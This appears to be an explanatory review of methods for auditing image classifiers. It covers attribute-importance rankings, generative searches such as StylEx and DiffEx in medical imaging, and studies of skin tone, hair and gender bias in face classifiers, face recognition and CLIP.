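A ranking needs its own measure of uncertainty because a slight change in two features' importance scores can swap their places. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations each from bicycle rental data and ranked the features of the same model on each sample. One order appeared in 69% of the samples, and another that swapped the month and working-day features appeared in 29%.

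Their remedy is to compare every pair of features with a statistical test, correct for the number of tests, and give each feature a range of possible ranks. If two attributes are reliably above lipstick and five reliably below it on a list of 12, lipstick ranks somewhere from third to seventh. The tests should be paired when the auditor edits the same faces for every attribute. A list of 36 attributes has 630 pairs, so the correction is strict and the ranges may be wide. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes a procedure that needs fewer comparisons, for auditors who care only about the top of the list. It tests whether the first attribute outranks all those below it, then the second, and stops at the first failure. These methods account only for sampling error, so consistent errors in the edited images will still produce a stable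 but wrong ranking.

An auditor can also check the top-ranked attributes by comparing their effect with that of randomly selected ones. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports that removing the ten highest-ranked concepts from CLIP's internal representation changed its prediction on 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. A similar test with edited images would show whether the top attributes matter as a group, but not whether their order is right.

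For another auditor to reproduce a ranking, the report should include:

- the full list of attributes, including any that the auditor dropped, and the exact wording of text instructions;
- the starting images, whether each edit added or removed the attribute, and what it replaced in cases such as hair colour;
- the editor's version and settings, and the rule for rejecting bad edits;
- the measured size of each intended change and of its side effects;
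- the importance formula, including whether it uses labels, scores or logits and whether it keeps the sign, with the settings of any search;
- the version and error rates of any attribute detectors;
- the results for each group and for any combinations tested;
- the number of faces and the range of ranks for each attribute.

The wording of the instructions may matter little, since Luo and colleagues got similar results for their age classifier with four different phrasings. The list of attributes matters more, because they rescale the sensitivities of all the attributes together before plotting them, and Shapley values divide the credit among whichever attributes are included. If the auditor also publishes the classifier's output for every image before and after each edit, others can recalculate the ranking with a different formula.

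## Finding influential attributes that nobody listed

Goldwasser and Hooker's ranking missed the effect of hair length because CelebA has no label for it. For some kinds of image, nobody could list every attribute that might matter. For example, classifiers can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes this task as challenging for doctors. Some methods therefore search for image changes that change the score, then ask people to identify what changed. In newer methods, AI models propose the attributes.

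### Searching a generator's style coordinates

StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), uses the StyleGAN2 generator. A long list of numbers called *style coordinates* controls how each layer of the generator draws the image. A single coordinate often controls one visible feature, such as glasses.

An ordinary generator may leave out the details that a classifier relies on. The researchers therefore train a new generator for each classifier, which itself stays fixed:

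1. An encoder *E* turns a photograph *x* into a code, and the system attaches the classifier's output *C*(*x*) to it.
2. A linear transformation turns this combined list into style coordinates, from which the generator draws a copy of the photograph, *x′*.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and generator to reduce the sum of four penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}.$$

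The first penalty is for images that a discriminator can tell from real ones, the second is a standard part of StyleGAN2 training, and the third is for differences between the copy and the original. The last penalty, $D_{KL}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)]$, is zero when the classifier gives both images the same output. If a tiny spot on a retina determines the output, the generator has to draw the spot to keep this penalty low.

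The search can then begin. To find what makes a classifier label faces "young", the researchers start with faces it does not label that way. They shift every style coordinate up and down on every face, generate the new images and record the change in the logit. With *u* for the logit of "young" and *x*₍ₛ,d₎ for the image after shifting coordinate *s* in direction *d*, the average effect over a set of *n* images is

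$$\bar{\Delta}(s,d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[u(x_{s,d}) - u(x)\big].$$

They discard coordinates that raise the average logit whether increased or decreased. From the rest, they keep the coordinate and direction with the largest effect. Before choosing the next one, they remove the images on which this coordinate had a large effect, because it already explains them.

Removing images makes the resulting list more varied than a simple ranking. Suppose that coordinate A raises the logit by 2.0 on 60 of 100 faces, B raises it by 1.8 on the same 60, and C raises it by 1.0 on the other 40. A ranking by average effect would be A, B, C. But after the search picks A and removes those 60 faces, B has no effect on the remaining faces, so the search picks C next. The list therefore covers more of the faces, but it isn't ordered by importance.

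Finally, people compare images before and after each shift and name what changed. The method can also explain the label of a single image by adding the most influential shifts one at a time until the label flips. For one diseased leaf, three changes that each had little effect on the score flipped the label when combined.

The researchers measured how often changing up to ten of the top coordinates could flip the classifier's label, using 1,000 random images. On faces, this worked for 93.9% of images with an age classifier and 83.2% with a gender classifier. A generator trained without the classifier did almost as well on faces (93.0% and 82.7%), but its rate was only 58.2% on leaves, compared with 91.2% for the generator trained with the classifier. On retinas, the rate fell from 100% to zero because the generator trained without the classifier drew only healthy retinas. For cats and dogs,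 changing ten coordinates flipped only 25% of the labels, and it took 40 to flip 94%. A high rate shows that the coordinates found are enough to change the label, but not that each of them matters.

### Eight medical classifiers

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to photographs of the eye and retina and to chest X-rays, with a different selection rule. They shift each coordinate by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation and calculate the share of images whose prediction changes by more than 0.15:

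$$R(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\lvert f(x_{i,s}) - f(x_i)\rvert > 0.15\,\big].$$

They keep the coordinates with the largest shares but remove any that change the prediction in opposite directions, to avoid shifts that push an image outside the range of real ones. The journal version (*eBioMedicine*, 2024) uses the same rule.

A coordinate that moves every prediction by 0.14 gets a share of zero under this rule, while one that moves a tenth of them by 0.16 gets 10%. If the prediction is a score between 0 and 1, images near the middle of the scale are also more likely to count, because the sigmoid is steepest there. The filter may discard an attribute that raises the score in one group and lowers it in another.

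A panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers then interpreted the changes. The table shows the main findings for each classifier. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Prediction | AUC | Changes that raised the score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract (eye) | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflex | Known signs |
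| Low haemoglobin (eye) | 0.791 | Fainter surface blood vessels; thicker eyeliner | Known sign; confounding by sex and age |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar (eye) | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin; thinner ring around the cornea | Possible gland disease; sicker patients had left the dataset |
| Smoker (retina) | 0.708 | Wider veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure (retina) | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
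| Male (retina) | 0.939 | More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina | Contrary to earlier research |
| Abnormal (chest X-ray) | 0.969 | Larger left ventricle; wider central chest; exposure | Known signs; exposure may reflect portable machines |
| Black (chest X-ray) | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones; smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Cause of bone difference unclear; others probably confounding |

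The known signs are a useful check, since a method that missed cataract spokes would be hard to trust. A list of medical signs would not have included eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and adding eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for "female". The panel concluded that this confounding would need correcting before anyone used such a classifier.

Some of the other interpretations are weaker. Three changes (to the choroid vessels, the ring around the cornea and the collarbones) had the opposite effect to the one the panel expected, and each time the panel suggested that a peculiarity of the dataset was the reason. These suggestions may be right, but they don't confirm the results, because the panel could also have explained the opposite results. Lang and colleagues present the suggestions as hypotheses and state that their method does not establish causes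 of disease.

The paper is also inconsistent about exposure. The classifier gives higher abnormality scores to underexposed X-rays according to the abstract and discussion, but to overexposed, darker ones according to the results section. The researchers intended to study classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8, but four of the eight have lower AUCs, two of them about 0.70. A change that moves the score of such a weak classifier may have little to do with the condition.

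### Five skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gave doctors a larger role. The study later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). It covers five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two are in smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two come from academic research (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller version of a competition winner.

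For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one generator on dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying skin scope, and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator turns an image into two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one it labels malignant. Unlike StylEx, it can change many attributes at once. An earlier version of the technique tended to change things that didn't affect the classifier, because its discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the target prediction. If malignant photographs often contained a ruler, the generator could add one whether or not the classifier used it. They removed the cause of this problem by comparing generated images with real images regardless of prediction.

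The researchers kept a photograph only if its two versions fell on the correct sides of the threshold for all five classifiers and both dermatologists accepted the quality of both versions. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The dermatologists judged each pair independently, without knowing which classifier it came from or which version was meant to look malignant. At first they described the differences in their own words. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to.

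| Attribute | Version in which it was more prominent | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Accepted sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant, for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Accepted sign |
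| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May indicate age or sun exposure; not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermoscopic images | May indicate the part of the body; doubtful |
| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | Almost certainly an artefact |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant on clinical images | Not an established sign |

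A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. ModelDerm's reversed response on dermoscopic images is less surprising given that it was trained only on clinical photographs. The response to darker surrounding skin is more worrying, because it could lead a classifier to label more harmless marks as malignant on people with dark skin. This response was strongest in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. But the generated images do not show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone, lighting or camera settings.

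How often the dermatologists noted an attribute does not measure its importance, because the frequency depends on how many photographs the attribute could apply to, what the generator tends to produce and what a doctor notices. A barely visible change could greatly affect the score but rarely be noted.

### Letting AI models propose attributes

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier and a person to name each coordinate. DiffEx, introduced by Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) in *Explaining in Diffusion*, avoids both. The researchers show a vision-language model, an AI model that handles pictures and text, a few sample images and ask for a hierarchy of attributes. For faces, this might contain "mouth features", below it "beard", and below that "goatee" and "Balbo". A ready-made diffusion editor then adds each attribute to *N* sample images, and the attribute's value is the classifier's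 average score afterwards:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i, s)\big).$$

Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a *beam search*. It scores the broadest groups and keeps the best few above a minimum score. It then adds more specific attributes from the next level down, and keeps a new combination only if it scores higher than the one it came from. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add.

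This saves many edits but can miss attributes. If the editor draws clear glasses when told to add "eyewear", and these don't affect the score, the search drops the whole group and never tries sunglasses. The search also looks only for higher scores, so an attribute that lowers the score for "young" will appear only if the auditor searches again for "old".

Kazimi and colleagues report that DiffEx found more attributes than StylEx, such as leaf vein colour and, in retinal images, macular holes. It also works on whole scenes, such as outfits and buildings, whereas StylEx is suited to single subjects. But DiffEx still tests only the attributes on a list, even if a model wrote that list. A longer list helps only if the image editor can draw the added attributes, and a general-purpose image model may not draw a medically accurate macular hole.

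Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let the list of attributes change during the audit. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes SAIA, an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that much stronger ones have since surpassed. The agent writes short programs that retrieve a classifier's highest-scoring images, generate or edit images, and read the scores. It uses the results to form a hypothesis, which it tests and revises until it reaches a conclusion.

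The agent's conclusion must then predict scores on new images. Another copy of the language model writes descriptions of two sets of images, and an image generator produces the images. Both sets show the object, but only one shows the attribute. If the sets' average scores are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. In one run, it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. But pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest, which gave the agent a narrower hypothesis to test. The agent can go through up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

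To measure accuracy, the researchers built 130 classifiers with 18 types of known dependencies. Each combines an object detector with an attribute detector, and lowers the object's score when the attribute is missing. A bird classifier, for example, might give its full score only to birds on a beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores better than the conclusions of three other automated methods did, including one that ran ten agents without self-reflection and kept the best answer. SAIA's advantage was modest when GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth. Even for strong dependencies, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description in only about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

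Ten other classifiers each depended on two attributes. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five classifiers that required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped searching once it had found one. It also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that favours men, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors were partly responsible. Most of the benchmark's attribute detectors take a written description as input, so the benchmark can't show whether SAIA would find an attribute that is hard to put into words.

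In tests of widely used models, SAIA found that CLIP gives higher scores for "teacher" when the picture shows a classroom, and that YOLOv8, tested here for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These comparisons use separately generated images rather than edited pairs, so the higher "teacher" scores may come from something other than the classroom, such as the teacher's pose.

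### Naming a visual change

Someone has to name each coordinate by looking at its effect, so *Explaining in Style* tested whether different people see the same thing. Participants watched two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two new animations showed the same attribute. They were right 98% of the time for the age classifier and 92% for the leaf classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, people described each change in one to four words. For all but one coordinate, the descriptions all shared a word, and everyone used "glasses" for the age classifier's top coordinate.

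An attribute name can be imprecise even when people agree on it. The dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit recorded darker surrounding skin in many pairs, but the change was sometimes a dark rim that made the lesion look larger, sometimes a deeper shadow, and sometimes darker skin everywhere. Each would suggest a different fault in the classifier. They also recorded pinker skin, but this was often a uniform tint across the whole picture, which points to lighting or colour balance.

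Some influential attributes have no name. Lang and colleagues found coordinates whose effects were visible in an animation, but experts could not describe them clearly or explain them. DeGrave discusses the possibility that medical classifiers use "AI-specific" attributes that people struggle to recognise. In one study he cites, hand-designed features explained only part of a classifier's ability to tell sex from retinal images. An auditor should report unnamed coordinates too, because listing only the named ones makes the classifier look more understandable than it is.

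### Chance findings and exaggerated effects

Searching thousands of style coordinates produces chance findings, just as testing thousands of labels does. Suppose a generator has 5,000 coordinates, and changing any one of them moves individual scores up or down with a standard deviation of 0.10 but has no average effect. If each coordinate is tested on 100 images, its measured average has a standard error of 0.01. The largest of the 5,000 averages will typically be about 0.038 above or below zero. That is nearly four standard errors, which would look like a firm result if it were the only coordinate tested.

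Selection also exaggerates real effects, as it does with labels. If 20 coordinates each truly raise the score by 0.05, the largest of the 20 measured effects will be about 0.07. Many of the top coordinates in StylEx have effects too large for chance to explain, so the problem is worst further down the list.

Searches by people and by agents can both mistake chance differences for real ones. DeGrave and colleagues assigned an attribute a direction if the dermatologists noted it more than twice as often in one version as in the other. If four notes were split at random between the versions, they would meet this rule 62% of the time, and 20 notes would meet it about 12% of the time. The direction is clear for darker lesions but may be uncertain for attributes noted less often.

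An agent that tries many hypotheses can also find one that fits by chance. A useless description, which predicts whether an image will score high or low no better than a coin toss, has a 6% chance of being right on at least 14 of 20 images. If the agent tries ten such descriptions, the chance that at least one does this well is 45%.

### What the generator cannot draw

These searches can find only what their image generators can produce. The ordinary generator that produced only healthy retinas would have led an auditor to conclude that no visible change affected the disease classifier. DeGrave and colleagues changed their generator's design partly to preserve fine details, and they found that hair influenced some of the classifiers. A blurrier generator could have hidden that influence.

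Features that are rare in the photographs, such as sticking plasters near a mole, are also easy to miss. StyleGAN generators work best on standardised images like X-rays and have more trouble with skin photographs, where the background, angle and lighting vary. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no unexpected dependencies.

### Confirming a finding on new images

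A discovery such as "eyeliner raises the score for low haemoglobin" combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that shifting a certain coordinate raises the score, and the second is that eyeliner is the change responsible.

To check the coordinate, the auditor can write down the expected direction and then apply the same shift to photographs that were not used to train the generator or in the search. The useless coordinate that measured 0.038 would then probably measure between −0.02 and 0.02. An auditor who tests ten candidates this way needs to correct for only ten tests, not 5,000. The auditor can use random coordinates as controls, shifting them enough to change the picture by a similar amount.

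This does not test whether the attribute was named correctly, because the same generator will repeat the same side effects. To test that, the auditor has to make the named change in another way. DeGrave and colleagues did this for pinkness by using a colour formula to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images received more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change for any classifier was a fall of 0.17, in DeepDerm's output. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on colour, although the original 100 photographs came from the same collection. The researchers did not confirm most of the other attributes this way, because they could not reliably add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

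Sometimes the auditor can change the real object. DeGrave describes a study in which investigators compared a skin-cancer classifier's output before and after someone marked the skin with violet surgical ink. The output changed, so the classifier was relying partly on the ink. An auditor could test eyeliner the same way, by photographing each volunteer with and without it, minutes apart and under the same light. If the score did not change, the original effect may have come from something else that the generator altered, such as the colour of the eyelid, or the real eyeliner may have been thinner than the eyeliner in the generated images. Comparing the photographs with the generated images would help to tell which.

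## What photographs and controlled images show about group bias

### Gender Shades and two replications

Gender Shades, the 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial services that label faces as female or male. The researchers collected 1,270 portraits of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale based on how skin reacts to sunlight. Pose, lighting and expression varied little. All three services were much less accurate on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned women or on men of either skin type.

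In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) assembled a close replica of this collection, with 1,204 portraits, and tested the August 2018 version of IBM's service, one of the three. The service outputs a class score for "male" and assigns that label when the score is above 0.5. In *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar (2019) used the replica to test DEX, an open-source classifier with the same kind of output. The table gives the share of people each classifier misclassified. The last two rows are for classifiers trained for the 2018 study on faces cropped to leave out the hair.

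| Classifier | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's service | 17.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| DEX | 22.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hair cropped, IBM image features | 33.7% | 19.4% | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| Hair cropped, ResNet-50 image features | 17.5% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

The usual explanation was that the classifiers had learned from photographs of mostly light-skinned people and so performed badly on dark skin. If so, lightening a woman's skin and changing nothing else should remove many of the errors. The portraits alone cannot show whether skin colour caused the errors, because the women in the African and European parliaments also differ in hairstyle, makeup and facial structure.

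### Recolouring the skin

Muthukumar and colleagues changed skin colour by arithmetic instead of with an image generator, because the available generators were trained on unbalanced celebrity photographs. They described each pixel by its brightness and two colour values. In the portraits, light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. Their first method finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and shifts it by a constant. The second, called optimal transport, adjusts the brightness values so that their whole distribution matches that of a lighter or darker face, while changing the picture as little as possible. The second method's images look more natural, but each took up to a minute to produce.

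On most portraits of dark-skinned women, lightening the skin hardly changed the score from IBM's service. The score changed by more than 0.1 on 13% of the portraits with the first method and 23% with the second. Of the 212 dark-skinned women, 5 received the correct label only after lightening with the first method, and 9 only after lightening with the second. Darkening the 296 light-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

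That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Lightening can correct labels only for the women the service misclassified. At an error rate of 17.5% there were about 37 of them, so nine corrections are about a quarter of the errors. If no other labels changed, the error rate would fall to about 13%, which is still almost nine times the rate for light-skinned women. DEX's results are similar, with 8 and 10 corrections among 177 women. Both lightening methods also lowered DEX's average score for "male" on these women by a small but statistically significant amount. Skin colour seems to account for a minority of the gap.

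Scores may also understate the effect, because both classifiers gave most of the women scores very close to 0 or 1. Neither study compares logits.

Muthukumar acknowledges that the recolouring ignores lighting and the way skin colour varies across a face, and suggests that the ideal experiment would be to photograph the same people before and after tanning. The DEX results also leave out portraits in which standard face detectors failed to find the face, which were 16.5% of the portraits of dark-skinned women and 8.4% of those of light-skinned women. In practice, a person whose face a system cannot find gets no label, so an audit should count these failures too.

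### Hair length

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the dark-skinned women whom IBM's service labelled male had short hair. They sorted all the women by hair length and found that the service correctly classified 75% of dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For light-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. In this collection, 72% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women.

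These figures suggest that differences in hair length explain roughly a little under a third of the gap. Weighting each accuracy by how common that hair length is gives about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women, a gap of 15 percentage points. (The paper's overall accuracies are two to three points higher, so its figures are not quite consistent.) If the dark-skinned women had short hair as often as the light-skinned women, their accuracy would be 84% and the gap would be 11 points.

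Muthukumar and colleagues ruled out hair as the cause because the gap persisted in classifiers they trained on cropped faces. But classifiers trained without hair have to rely on other features, so this result shows only that a gap can arise without hair. IBM's service may still have used it. The researchers suggest that the gap could instead come from differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, or from the heavy makeup of the celebrities in the training photographs.

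Balakrishnan and colleagues used their matched faces to test hair length directly. They trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced by race, and converted the class scores to labels. Both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women in another replica of the parliamentary portraits, as the commercial services had. The researchers then ran both classifiers on the 5,335 generated adult faces left from their 1,000 grids of eight.

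In the matched images, skin tone had little effect on errors, although the photographs had suggested that both skin tone and gender mattered. Among people of the same gender and hair length, error rates did not differ consistently between light and dark skin. Error rates were higher for women with shorter hair, whatever their skin tone. After regression adjustment for other differences between the images, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all affected the error rate, while skin tone had a negligible effect.

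The gender gap depends partly on the threshold. At 0.5, most of the errors were on women, but a threshold of 0.8 gave the fewest errors in total. Age affected the gap too, and the classifier trained on CelebA often labelled young boys as female.

Neither the regression nor the comparisons within each gender showed a consistent effect of skin colour on errors. Opposite effects for women and men could cancel out in the regression, but they are unlikely to fully explain its result because the comparisons within each gender would not hide them.

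The two research groups agree that skin colour explains little of the gap but disagree about hair, and both may be right about their own classifiers. A generator that makes skin darker probably also changes the nose and lips, because these features go together in its training photographs. If so, the small effect of "skin colour" in the grids already includes some effect of facial structure. That would be evidence against facial structure as the explanation for these two classifiers, though not for IBM's service.

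### Why people can still face unequal errors

A classifier can be wrong more often about dark-skinned women, as in Gender Shades, even if skin colour has no direct effect on its predictions. Suppose that a classifier is wrong about 20% of women with short hair and 4% of women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. A controlled comparison would find that skin colour has no effect. But if 72% of dark-skinned women and 46% of light-skinned women have short hair, as in the replica, the classifier will be wrong about 15.5% of the dark-skinned women and 11.4% of the light-skinned women. Jung and colleagues found the same kind of conflict between fairness measures when hair length was correlated with sex.

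The observational and controlled comparisons can therefore both be correct. Someone deciding whether to use a service on a given population needs the observational figure, while the controlled figure is the one needed to repair the classifier.

Balakrishnan and colleagues show how the choice of test images affects repairs. An engineer who had only the parliamentary portraits might add more dark-skinned women to the training data. With the matched faces, the engineer might instead add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and teenagers. The researchers also argue that estimates from controlled images apply to new populations, because the estimates describe the classifier and not the people in the test. An auditor could combine these estimates with the frequency of each attribute in a population to predict the classifier's error rates there, as in the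 example above. This works only if each attribute has the same effect regardless of the others, and the researchers' own results for age and gender contradict that assumption.

### Skin tone and hue in commercial services

Newer versions of the commercial services make far fewer errors on women, but their output still changes with skin colour. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measured skin colour by tone, from light to dark, and hue, from red to yellow. They used an encoder and a GAN to make lighter, darker, redder and yellower versions of 30,000 celebrity photographs, then sent them to services from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai and to a public classifier trained on FairFace. They compared the labels, not the class scores, assigned to each edited image and to an unedited reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of people whose gender label matched the one in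 the dataset.

| Classifier | Men: darker | Men: unedited | Men: lighter | Women: darker | Women: unedited | Women: lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 97.7 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Microsoft | 97.7 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Clarifai | 92.2 | 85.9 | 80.1 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| FairFace | 96.6 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

Lighter skin pushed all four classifiers towards "female" and darker skin pushed them towards "male", the same direction as the errors in Gender Shades. Darkening the skin more than tripled the Amazon classifier's errors on women, lowering its accuracy on them from 99.7% to 98.8%. Its total errors still fell, because errors on men fell by more. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that darker skin helps the classifier.

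Hue had little effect on the gender labels but a larger effect on the smile labels. A test that measured only light and dark would have missed the second effect. When the skin became redder, the share of unsmiling people correctly labelled as not smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8% at Microsoft and from 93.7% to 86.4% at Amazon. Both services also recognised more of the real smiles. The published accuracies imply that redder skin raised the overall share of people labelled as smiling by about 7 percentage points at Microsoft and 6 at Amazon.

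The edits may have changed more than colour. Thong and colleagues report that their method sometimes altered the background or the direction of the eyes. More seriously, lighter skin may be correlated with femininity in the training photographs, so that the "lighter" edit also makes a man's face slightly more feminine. That alone could produce the pattern in the gender table. The recolouring experiments changed only brightness, so they cannot have this problem, and they found a smaller shift in the same direction. Some of the effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

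### Face recognition

Face recognition systems compare two pictures rather than labeling one. They return a similarity score and treat the pictures as the same person if the score is above a threshold. They can make a false match, which accepts two different people as one, or a false non-match, which rejects two pictures of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial systems by comparing both error rates between demographic groups at a fixed threshold. An auditor needs both rates because a single threshold can give one group more false matches and another more false non-matches.

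Liang and colleagues built a controlled version of such a test. They generated six "people" from each of 100 starting faces, with one person for each combination of two genders and three racial groups (White, Black and East Asian). They varied each person's pose, lighting, expression and age, which gave 10,200 images. From these images, they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people.

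Generated people have no real identities, so the researchers used human judgments to decide which pairs matched. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and used the average of the other five to determine the correct answer.

All three publicly available recognition models tested had the lowest error rates on White faces. When the pose changed, one model did much worse on Black women than on any other group, and when the age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Differences between women and men were less consistent. Pose and expression affected the models more than lighting and age did.

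Race clearly matters here, whereas skin colour had almost no effect in the gender classifiers studied by Balakrishnan and colleagues. These findings are compatible because recognising a person is a different task from classifying gender, and because the edits here changed the racial appearance of the whole face. The results therefore do not show whether skin colour or facial structure causes the extra errors.

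The generator could have caused the gap. If it drew Black faces with less variety, pairs of different Black people would look more alike, and any recognition system would confuse them more often. Human raters found the pairs about equally similar in every group, which is some evidence against this. However, people are better at telling apart faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world.

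A small set of photographs can make this kind of test look more precise than it is. Thong and colleagues ran three recognition models on 1,000 pairs of real photographs and concluded that all three favoured light skin and red hues. One of the models, ArcFace, was 95.5% accurate on light-skinned people and 94.4% accurate on dark-skinned people. Its overall accuracy implies that only about 280 pairs showed dark skin, so the 1.1-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance.

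### Social judgements in CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, can score a face against any description, including ones that no photograph could justify. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, compared faces with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". CLIP turns the picture and the phrase into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and the similarity score is higher the closer the vectors are in direction.

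Some groups scored higher than others even for the neutral phrase "a photo of a person", so the researchers subtracted that score from the score for each judgement. They took the adjectives for these judgements from two social psychology theories of how people judge others by qualities such as warmth and competence. The 18,000 images came from the synthetic faces of Liang and colleagues.

To compare attributes, the researchers repeatedly picked two images that differed in only one attribute and recorded the absolute difference in score. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Replacing the face with another from the same group changed them most. Attributes not protected by discrimination law thus affected the scores about as much as protected ones.

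The order depends partly on the size of the edits. The researchers required a minimum visible difference for age and smiling, but there is no common unit for comparing a wide smile with ten added years. The test did not detect a difference between the effects of lighting and age (*p* = 0.06), but this does not show that they are equal. Absolute differences also do not show what kind of change occurred. Lighting raised or lowered the scores for flattering and unflattering words together, so it seems to affect how readily CLIP associates the picture with any description, whereas smiling made the scores more favourable.

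When frowning, Black women had the lowest scores of any group on seven of the eight social dimensions. Their scores for warmth and competence also rose most steeply as they smiled, and those with the broadest smiles had the highest competence scores of all. An audit that used only neutral expressions or averaged over expressions would have missed this pattern.

Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 50,000 real photographs from two public collections. The groups overlapped much more in these photographs, and the distinctive age pattern seen for Black women in the controlled images was no longer visible, probably because differences in expression, lighting and pose obscured it. In the parliamentary portraits, an uncontrolled attribute had instead made skin colour look more important than it was. Confounding can therefore hide a bias as well as create the appearance of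 one, so finding no difference between groups of photographs is weak evidence that a classifier ignores group membership. The synthetic faces may also exaggerate how distinct the groups are, because the generator made them by moving along a few fixed directions.

### Forced choices

The tool Twitter used to crop thumbnails kept one face when a tall picture contained two. Thong and colleagues tested it on 22,500 pairs made from portraits of 739 people. They estimated that it would keep a light-skinned face over a dark-skinned one 61% of the time, and a redder face over a yellower one 58% of the time. This comparison is observational because the two faces in each pair belonged to different people.

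A forced choice shows which option a system ranks higher but not by how much. Suppose a model scores one face at 0.51 and another at 0.50 on every photograph. It would pick the first face every time, and an auditor would record a win rate of 100%, but the score sensitivity would be only 0.01. Forced choices can therefore detect very small differences, but they can also make them look large.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used forced choices and two other test formats. They started with 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. They then used an image editor, Nano Banana Pro, to change only the face, making ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. They call the resulting 480 images FOCUS and the set of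 tests REFLECT. They tested five models that answer questions about pictures, all since surpassed by newer ones: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2.

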